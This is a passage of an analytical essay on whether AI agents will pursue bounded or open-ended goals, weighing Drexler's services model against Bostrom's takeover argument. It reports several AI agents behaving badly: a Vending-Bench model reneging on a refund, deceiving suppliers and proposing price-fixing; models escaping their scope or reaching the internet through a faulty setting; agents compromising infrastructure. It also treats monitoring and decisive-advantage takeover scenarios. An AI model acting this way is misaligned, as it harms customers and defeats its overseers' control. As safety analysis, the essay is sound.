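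The design supports both goals equally well, because the inbox and timers are the same whichever instruction the florist gives. If the inbox stayed empty for a month, an agent that only answered enquiries would hardly run. An agent looking for customers would be busy the whole time, because it could set its own timers and there would always be another venue to contact.

What the model learns will depend on how its developer scores the runs in training. If each run is scored separately, the model gets no credit for a customer who appears two weeks later. But people buy a persistent agent for what it achieves over weeks, so developers have a reason to score many runs together. Each episode would then last weeks, and the model could learn goals that extend at least that far. Scoring each run separately is safer in this respect, but it might make the agent worse at the job its owner bought it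 for.

Memory has received too little attention in this debate. Drexler listed it among the things developers could choose not to give a language model, and Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI without it. Developers of persistent agents have now added it as a selling point.

Owners may also know less about their agent's memory than about anything else it does. Search Engine Journal notes that people can't view or edit a Dot's individual memories, and that disconnecting an app doesn't erase what the Dot has already saved from it. Engadget reports that users have to delete the Dot to clear everything it retains. This would complicate a search for hidden goals. An agent that left notes for its own later use would look suspicious in a one-off test, but a Dot saves private notes as part of its normal work, so an investigator would have to read them and work out what they were for.

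### How much people leave to their agents

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* puts the number of users in the first week at more than 500,000. These figures show that people are curious about personal agents, but not how many still have one a month later or what they have asked it to do.

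Better evidence on how much people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents have been in use for longer. In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its programming agent, Claude Code, which outsiders can't check. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds between a user's messages. The longest 0.1 percent of these stretches rose from just under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. They lengthened fairly steadily, without a jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that the increase came partly from users learning to trust the agent with more.

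Anthropic also measured how often people let Claude Code take every action without asking. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving individual steps and started watching for problems, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

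People voluntarily give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience, which is a problem for any forecast that relies on that approval to keep agents bounded. But this isn't evidence that they want the work to go on forever, since a programmer who lets an agent run for 45 minutes usually wants a working program at the end. Code is also unusually easy to check and undo, so the same person might be much more careful with an agent that sends payments.

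Some people add limits that no company requires. When the investor Dorothy Chang hosted a dinner for technology founders in New York, 14 of the guests' agents held their own conversation in an online chatroom. She limited it to 30 minutes, banned links and allowed the agents to share only what their owners had agreed to. Her caution is encouraging, but someone hosting an experiment is likely to be more careful than someone using the same agent every day.

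The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, describes the controls less favorably. It rated 30 widely used agents on a scale of autonomy from 1 to 5. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5, where a person has little chance to intervene before the work is finished. For several products, the researchers found no documented way to stop an agent. Some business platforms offered only a switch that stopped every agent at once. Developers had published safety evaluations of how their products behave as agents for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

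The Index appeared before Muse, Dots and Duet, which have more visible controls than many of those earlier products. The companies may have been responding to criticism, or buyers may have become more nervous as they connected agents to their bank cards and email. But the earlier products sold well enough without good stopping controls, so it is hard to argue that customers will always insist on them.

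Large companies are adopting agents too. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of firms reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from the first finding, but not obviously from the second. "Scaling agents" also covers everything from a bot that sorts invoices to one that plans a sales campaign, so the survey doesn't show how many of these agents have open-ended goals.

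### Telling an agent to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has studied how they behave when their goal is profit. Its Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. These tasks are easy on any single day, but doing them consistently for months is difficult.

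The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for a person who tried the same simulation. But its results varied greatly, and even good models had runs that collapsed. In one, the model misunderstood a delivery, decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Models at that stage couldn't reliably pursue revenue for a few simulated months, let alone indefinitely.

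The second edition of the test, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Several generations of stronger models have followed.

Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance after one year. It promised a customer a refund, then didn't pay it because every dollar counted. It also misled suppliers to get better prices. In a version of the test with several competing machines, it proposed that the owners fix their prices. Andon Labs noticed signs that the model had identified the test as a simulation, so it might have behaved better with real customers.

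In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.6 had an open-ended goal even though its run had a deadline, like the trading program that shuts down at the closing bell. The deadline limited how long it could earn money, but not what it would do to earn more before then. Its methods, which included cheating customers and fixing prices, were also fairly ordinary. A dishonest shopkeeper might do the same without any interest in acquiring power beyond the shop.

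In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025, with instructions to make a profit. The small shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in a month. Employees persuaded the agent to give discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes, bought as a novelty, for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, saying it would keep the request in mind.

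By December 2025, newer models and better tools had mostly eliminated the shop's weekly losses. According to Anthropic, making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a quote, helped a great deal. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. It was supposed to enforce discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop also nearly agreed to buy onions in advance at a fixed price before an employee pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures.

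All of these agents were given a goal with no upper limit, but they behaved very differently. The early shopkeeper was too eager to please to make any money, while Opus 4.6 was ruthless in the simulation. Some of the difference came from the instructions, since "do whatever it takes" encourages more extreme behavior than "make a profit". But much of it probably came from the models. The shopkeeper had been trained to be helpful to whoever was talking to it, and this outweighed what its owner had asked for. Giving an agent an open-ended goal therefore doesn't reliably make it pursue that goal hard, although newer models seem to do so more effectively.

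The shop in Project Vend lost $200 in the spring of 2025 but was making money by the end of the year, so the early failures are not good evidence that open-ended agents won't work. Project Vend better supports the view that rules about how an agent works help it make a profit. This is a reason to limit an agent's means, but such limits leave its goal as open-ended as before.

### Bills and closed doors

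An agent costs money each time it runs. If one checked for work every 15 minutes at 5 cents a check, its 96 daily checks would cost about $144 a month, far more than a $20 subscription would cover. Companies therefore limit how much an agent can do. Claude Duet's background monitoring counts toward the customer's normal usage limits, and Anthropic was still adjusting how often Duet checks accounts. Conversations with a Dot are free, but according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*, work toward a goal uses up the customer's allowance.

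A monthly usage limit caps how much an agent can do but doesn't change its goal. An agent looking for sales leads stops when its allowance runs out and starts again when the allowance renews. If the leads bring in more than they cost, its owner will use the income to buy a larger allowance, so cost is a weak restraint on open-ended goals when the agent is profitable.

Costs are also falling fastest for the longest jobs. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 40 percent less on typical work. The company gives this as one reason always-on agents have become practical. If the price of those 15-minute checks fell by 78 percent, they would cost about $32 a month instead of $144. The 78 percent figure comes from the seller and covers a single benchmark, but it suggests that cost will restrain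 persistent agents less each year.

Other businesses have also restricted agents. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace, calling it an unauthorised agent and raising concerns about how it identified itself and handled customers' login details. Meta disputed this and said Muse can't see passwords or payment information. Yelp and Delta Air Lines have reportedly moved to block agents from several companies, citing data scraping and their terms of service. Meta has also been testing a service in which human contractors take over phone calls that Muse can't complete.

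These barriers bound agents by limiting what they can reach, but nobody designed them for that purpose. A shop that blocks agents today may welcome them once they bring in enough customers. And a superintelligence might get around a block that stops Muse by passing for a human shopper or hiring a person to make the purchase.

### Who pays for the mistakes

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

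The sum was small, but the principle matters for agents that can sign contracts and spend money. If a company must pay for whatever its agent does, it has a reason to limit the agent to actions whose costs it can predict. That reason weakens if the company pays for only part of the damage, as with Grace's relentless sales agent.

The law doesn't yet make companies pay for all the harm their agents cause. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. But it covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost data. Much of the harm an agent might do in pursuit of revenue is commercial, and a firm that lost a contract because an agent misled it would have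 to rely on other laws.

Approval rules may partly protect sellers against such claims, since a customer who has pressed "approve" will find it harder to blame the company. Some limits apply even if the user approves. For example, Anthropic doesn't let Claude Duet trade securities or move money between accounts. A rule like this still works when the user is careless or doesn't understand the request. However, it covers only the actions that Anthropic thought to list, and the company could remove it once customers ask for the feature and the agent has a better record. Most of these limits exist because today's agents make mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge what is urgent and misread context. As agents become more reliable, that reason for limiting them will weaken, but they may be no less likely to have unwanted goals.

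### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the company's internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope it was given. OpenAI confirmed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also said it now requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

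OpenAI had already paused training twice, first after the break-in at Hugging Face and again in September, after a model in training exploited a faulty setting and reached the internet. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

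The shelved release is probably the best commercial evidence for the bounded forecast. A company in a close race gave up revenue, at least for a time, because its new model didn't keep to its tasks. Customers who connect an agent to their email and bank cards have little use for one that adds its own goals, so in this case making the model safer also helps sell it, as Drexler predicted would often happen.

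But the evidence is about whether models stay within their scope, and a model could do that while pursuing an open-ended goal. The florist's agent could look for customers every day for ten years and still pass OpenAI's test, as long as it used only the tools and contacts she had approved. OpenAI has good reason to fix the problem it found, and fixing it would make open-ended agents easier to sell.

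OpenAI also does not require perfect behaviour from the model alone. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that attacked targets outside its scope in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation when its filters were off. OpenAI released it with those filters, along with monitoring and permission checks. This may be sensible engineering, since no single safeguard is certain to work, but it means that keeping a Dot within its task depends partly on the safeguards around the model. The model in September found a gap of this kind in one faulty setting, and a superintelligence might be better at finding such gaps than any present model.

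Developers may use models internally that they have decided not to sell. OpenAI describes three stages in which it first trains and tests a model in isolation, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally offers it to customers. Each stage requires its own safety review. The most capable system at any time may therefore be available only to its developer's staff, and the jobs they give it may differ from the ones advertised.

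## Automated research as a test case

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to automate research with their own models, starting with research on AI. This work has no natural end, because finding a better way to train a model usually raises new questions, and a still better model would always be worth having. Research should therefore be the work most likely to need a system with an open-ended goal.

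### Faster progress without a self-improving agent

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Most people who later worried about this pictured one agent repeatedly rewriting itself. Drexler thought the explosion was plausible but didn't think it required such an agent. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks (standard tests), searching for better network architectures and designing chips. He predicted that companies would automate these tasks bit by bit and keep research organised in the familiar way.

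Suppose one AI service designs a faster chip. The chip lets another service train a better programming model, and engineers use that model to improve the software that designs chips. AI technology as a whole gets better at improving itself, but no program in the loop changes itself or needs a goal beyond its own task. Drexler saw no obvious limit to how fast this process could go.

He also expected researchers to do less technical work and spend more time describing tasks and evaluating results. The process could produce useful agents but would not depend on them. He reasoned that a system able to improve itself could also improve other software, so its developers would already have what they needed to speed up research. He thought that sealing the whole process inside one agent would make it no better at research, a claim that experiments can check.

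### Endless discoveries and endless goals

A group at Google DeepMind seems to take the opposite view. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. The observer sees the outputs one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average:

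Novel: for any t and any later T, there is an output T′ after T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose someone has read a laboratory's first ten papers. The laboratory's work is novel if she would predict the twentieth paper badly and some later paper even worse. It is learnable if reading more of the earlier papers helps her predict the twentieth. A television showing random static does not meet both conditions, because once she knows it is static she has nothing left to learn. Neither does a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels, because past channels don't help her predict the next.

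Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended in this sense. They define such an AI as one that can do a wide range of tasks better than any human. People discover new things without end, so the AI would have to be able to do that too. A fixed collection of data can't supply endless novelty, because an observer who has learned all of it will find nothing in it surprising. The AI would therefore have to propose ideas, test them and build on the results, much as scientists do.

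This definition concerns what a system produces, whereas an open-ended goal is one that no amount of effort can complete. A system can be open-ended in one sense but not the other. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because, as it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. But its goal was to win a game of Go, and every game ends. A machine that makes as many identical paperclips as possible has an open-ended goal, but an observer would soon learn nothing new from the paperclips. An open-ended process may also stop producing anything new. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, produced new behaviour for about a month of training before it levelled off.

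So the argument gives us much more reason to expect endless search than to expect systems with endless goals. Drexler described general AI as an "open-ended service" that keeps providing new services. A whole laboratory could satisfy the definition even if every person and program in it worked on bounded tasks.

The two views do conflict over how easily people could direct the search. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could change. They also discuss agents that set their own goals as one way to keep discoveries coming. If using such agents turned out to be the best way to do research, laboratories would have a reason to build them.

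### A program that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that comes close to the self-improving agent Drexler thought unnecessary. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and ordinary software that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite that software but not the language model.

In each round, an outer program picks a "parent" from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test of 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later agent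 may build on it. The best agent's ancestors from rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents.

Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 rounds, or about two weeks. The best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, while the original agent solved 20 percent. Its improvements included viewing a file a few lines at a time and choosing the best of several attempts at a problem. These changes also helped when the researchers put a different language model into the agent, so they weren't specific to one model.

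The search is open-ended in roughly Hughes's sense, but its objective is bounded. The researchers chose the test, on which no agent can score above 100 percent, and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping offspring, which the agents can't edit. Each parent decides which feature to add but not what counts as an improvement. Its job ends when it has added the feature, and only the outer program continues the search.

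However, one comparison counts against Drexler. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, instead of letting improved agents do so, progress soon slowed. Drexler could reply, much as he argued in 2019, that each parent agent edits a copy of itself, and that whether this counts as self-modification depends on where we draw the boundary around the system. But he also expected the systems that develop AI to be distinct from their products, and in this experiment the search did better when the agents it produced became developers themselves.

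Other systems go further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem, so development and use happen at the same time. Changing the method is still different from changing the objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could let the tasks evolve along with the agents, so no single objective would limit it. That would be a much bigger departure from Drexler's model.

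AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found new results in mathematics, stays closer to his description. It improves a program that solves somebody's problem, rather than its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model modifies the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool.

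The user also has to state the problem and supply a first, usually crude, solution. This can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists spent many months working out what to ask AlphaEvolve for, because they discovered some of the constraints only by running it. For example, someone who wants a faster program may not think to say that it must also fit in memory until the first results are too large. These specialists were describing tasks and evaluating results, as Drexler had predicted. But when each problem takes months of human effort, a company has a strong reason to want an AI that can work out the right question itself.

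### What the laboratories reported in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a model. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

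By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full day to the total. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

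OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Agents wrote far more code than in January and did more experiment monitoring and technical troubleshooting. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. This fits Drexler's prediction, although the amount of text is a poor measure of who is in charge, since it may take only one sentence to cancel a project.

Anthropic published a different measure on September 17. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. On the scale Anthropic used, which the research group Epoch AI developed, "leads" means something narrower than deciding what to study.

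| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Collaborates (AL3)** | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 90 percent at this level or above |
| **Leads (AL4)** | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26 percent |
| **Fully autonomous (AL5)** | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None in the areas measured |

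A task that Claude leads still begins with a person's request, so it could be one of the services Drexler describes, with a client and an endpoint.

At this scale, people rarely watch the work themselves. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000, for a total of more than 21,000 blocked actions in August. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People may choose the tasks and still see very little of how agents do them.

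All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records, including Slack messages, and OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report's claims about automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the new index, but the index would be more useful if outside evaluators verified some of its measurements, as Anthropic plans to let them do.

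### Two papers that nobody would publish

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting new data that differs from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further credit for experiments. Each wrote a paper, which the original authors reviewed as they would a conference submission.

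They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the basic design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on.

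Both agents also finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, despite encouragement to use it. They treated a question with no obvious end as a job to finish, which is almost the reverse of Bostrom's paperclip counter. But an open-ended goal might not have helped. The agents lacked the judgment to see that a result was inadequate and that they should start again, so an agent that never stopped might just have kept adding to a bad paper.

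Drexler might suggest a separate reviewing service. The automated reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but they mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The reviewers also rejected every draft in the agents' own review process, so we can't tell whether they would have recognised a good paper.

The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harder to please. Kapoor and his coauthor Narayanan had argued before that people would remain in charge of AI. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol, run with different software on one of the questions, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

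The results from Kirgis and colleagues are compatible with Anthropic's, because an agent could lead a quarter of a company's research tasks and still be unable to answer a research question by itself, if most of those tasks are engineering. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If raising scores is enough to advance AI, companies could make a lot of progress with bounded agents.

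### How far the prediction has held

Drexler's account fits the way laboratories organised their work in 2026 better than it fits the systems they used. People set the priorities, agents mostly worked on tasks that ended, and neither company reported an agent with a research programme of its own. But the same general-purpose models wrote the code, monitored the experiments and answered technical questions, so they were part of the development process as well as its products. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with saving its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model.

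Drexler also underestimated the need for supervision. He thought basic research would need little human intervention, because its results need not affect the world directly. But agents can affect the world while research is still under way. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that unreleased agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

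The part of Drexler's prediction that held hasn't been tested rigorously yet. While agents are bad at choosing and pursuing research questions, people will choose the questions for them, whether or not Drexler is right about what happens once agents improve. There is already some pressure to give agents more control. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as we would expect from Gwern Branwen's argument.

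Full automation wouldn't refute Drexler, since he expected it. Separate services, each stopping when its part is done, could take a project from finding a problem to deploying a solution with no human involvement. Evidence against him would be a persistent agent that keeps its own research agenda from one project to the next, decides how to build its successor, and outperforms a group of separate agents with the same computing power.

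Researchers could test this by combining the two experiments. They could give both arrangements several months and a set of unpublished research questions, then have experts grade the papers without knowing which arrangement produced them. If the persistent agent did much better, Drexler would be wrong that putting the whole process inside one agent adds nothing, and laboratories would have a strong reason to build such agents. If the separate agents did about as well, research would no longer be a good example of work that needs an open-ended system.

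OpenAI's plans for an automated researcher in 2028 may provide evidence sooner. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", made up of systems that can work indefinitely. OpenAI says the researcher will work under human supervision, which could mean that people choose every question or that they give the system one broad aim and check on it now and then.

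## Whether a few open-ended systems would be enough to matter

Even if the bounded forecast is almost right, and 9,999 of every 10,000 advanced AI systems do a defined job and stop, the exceptions could still matter. There may be so many systems that one in 10,000 is still a large number. The exceptions may also keep running long after the others have finished, and one of them may be very powerful.

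### The chance of at least one exception

If each system has a probability p of being open-ended, and one system's goals tell us nothing about another's, the probability that all N systems are bounded is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one exception is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000 and N at 50,000, the chance of at least one exception is about 99.3 percent, and we should expect about five. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows what p is. Predicting no exceptions at all is demanding, because keeping the chance of one below 1 percent among 50,000 systems would require p to be less than about 1 in 5 million.

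However, most AI systems are copies of a few models, and copies of one model share whatever goals it learned in training. Suppose the 50,000 systems consist of 10,000 copies of each of five models, and each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having learned an open-ended goal. The chance of any exception falls to about 0.05 percent, but an exception would mean 10,000 open-ended systems at once, so the expected number of open-ended systems is still five.

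Real copies would fall between these two cases, since they get different instructions and build up different memories. Some 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been very unlikely if each had gone wrong independently, but about 500 others stayed out of it. One system's behaviour could also spread through the messages the agents sent each other.

The goals users state depend less on the model. Millions of customers write their own instructions, and some will ask for something open-ended, such as a constant search for sales leads. But a company can block a kind of request for all its customers at once, so a lot depends on a few companies' rules and whether every company keeps them.

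Even a few companies may be enough for a harmful agent to be released, if each decides alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on its own judgment, somebody takes the step more often than would be best, even when all of them mean well. According to EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse*, the chance of a harmful step grows with the number of members who decide alone. Suppose 20 companies could release an agent that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 percent chance of misjudging this. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company releases the agent is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the companies shared their test results first, a single company that misjudged the agent would at least learn that the other 19 disagreed.

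### Systems built and systems running

To predict which systems will be running on a given day, we need to know how long they last as well as which ones people build. When systems start and stop at a steady rate, the number running is the number started each year multiplied by their average lifetime in years.

Suppose people start a million one-hour tasks every year. A year has 8,760 hours, so on average about 114 are running at once. Suppose people also start 100 systems a year that never stop. After ten years, 1,000 of them are running. Systems that never stop are then about 90 percent of those running, though only 0.01 percent of those started each year.

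These figures aren't estimates either, and the result depends heavily on how many short tasks there are. 1,000 permanent systems would equal about 3 percent of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform alone. A system also can't easily run forever, because somebody has to pay for the computing and developers retire old models. If the 100 systems started each year lasted two years on average, their number would level off at 200.

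A system that runs indefinitely can still have a bounded goal, as the thermostat does. But an open-ended system has a reason to avoid being switched off, so it might run for longer than its owner intended. It might also grow by acquiring more computers, or eventually by expanding into space. The number of systems would not reflect this growth. For example, a thousand small programs that look for sales leads could matter less than one system with a large data centre.

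### How one system could decide the outcome

Bostrom called the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he argues that a project gains this advantage if it is far enough ahead of its rivals, and that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead.

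How much such a lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and the rival may be too late even if its own takeoff has already begun.

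The leader must also want to use its advantage. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses in 1941 and 1942. A third thought the United States would probably not have accepted even odds of global supremacy or destruction, but that an AI indifferent to risk might. An open-ended goal makes such a gamble more attractive.

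Bostrom's argument requires the leading system to be open-ended. If five of 50,000 systems were open-ended, and those five were a random sample, the chance that the most capable system was among them would be 1 in 10,000. The chance may be higher because laboratories can give their best models long and difficult jobs before anyone else has access to them, and people have the most reason to want an open-ended agent for such jobs.

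Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a section to the same post, thought a small group was unlikely to get far enough ahead. New technologies usually spread, because their owners can earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. A small group with a better method also does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its method is overwhelmingly better. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. But the required gain falls as budgets rise, so a company that spent $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same output.

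One reader replied that an AI wouldn't have to produce more than everyone else if it could steal what they produced. Christiano thought that others were more likely to seize a rich firm's property than the firm was to seize theirs. He took more seriously the possibility that one resource could suddenly become much more valuable. If research capacity in AI turned out to be worth more than nearly everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

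The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought a slower takeoff might still allow a decisive strategic advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he considered a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably decisive during and after the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of four months to three years might be decisive in such a takeoff.

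He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose a company knows 100 useful ideas that its rival doesn't. If the rival acquires 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company needs 1,000 secret ideas, which is difficult if most new ideas come from elsewhere and are available to everyone.

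This is a good reason to expect leads to shrink while many organisations contribute to progress, but it doesn't apply if one company does much of the research itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to pull decisively ahead. Christiano agreed that a major country could do so, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might take control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns, without fighting it.

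### Many bounded systems against one

Drexler replies that a superintelligent agent could dominate an unprepared world, but not necessarily a prepared one. He distinguishes abilities that are enormous by today's standards from the "superpowers" in Bostrom's argument, which an agent has only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. If everyone has superintelligent services, an agent does not gain superpowers just by being superintelligent.

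His plan depends on people having those services before anyone builds a dangerous agent. Some services would then design attacks, and others would design defences against them. The simulated contests would deliberately give the attackers an advantage in the kinds of abilities they had, but give the defenders far more resources. Governments and other organisations would build the winning defences before they needed them, with a wide margin of safety. They would also monitor the physical resources of any person or machine they couldn't trust, to cap the damage it could do.

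None of this requires an AI that shares human values. People could use bounded services to design the defences and decide for themselves how to apply them. Drexler thinks this is more practical than building one trusted AI to run the world, since people would never agree on its values and powerful countries would try to stop it. He acknowledges that his sketch leaves many political questions open, including who would control the surveillance and how risk-averse governments might agree on it.

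General-purpose models make his timetable harder to keep, because the same model can design a defence or pursue an open-ended goal. Defenders get a head start only if developers give them access first, or if early models can design defences that also stop later models.

Drexler expects people to use diverse AI systems to check each other. But if most defenders run the same model as the attacker, they may share its blind spots, and if training gave that model an open-ended goal, some may share the goal too. Ten thousand defenders would then offer much less protection than ten thousand independent systems.

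### Speed, computing power and attack

Drexler accepts more of Bostrom's argument than his reply may suggest. He agrees that automated AI research could quickly open a large gap between first and second place, and that secret, rapidly improving tools could concentrate capability in one organisation. The advantage Bostrom describes exists only if everyone else is too weak to resist. They disagree mainly about how fast takeoff will be, who will have the computing power, and whether attackers will have an advantage over defenders.

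The speed of takeoff matters to Drexler because defences take time to build. If new security equipment takes two years to install and takeoff lasts three months, even an excellent design won't help. If takeoff lasts ten years, defenders could replace the equipment several times.

Drexler argues that computing power for AI will be spread so widely that no single system will ever have as much as the rest of the world combined. This seems likely as long as several companies own large data centres. It would be less likely if one company pulled far ahead, or if an AI agent took control of other people's computers.

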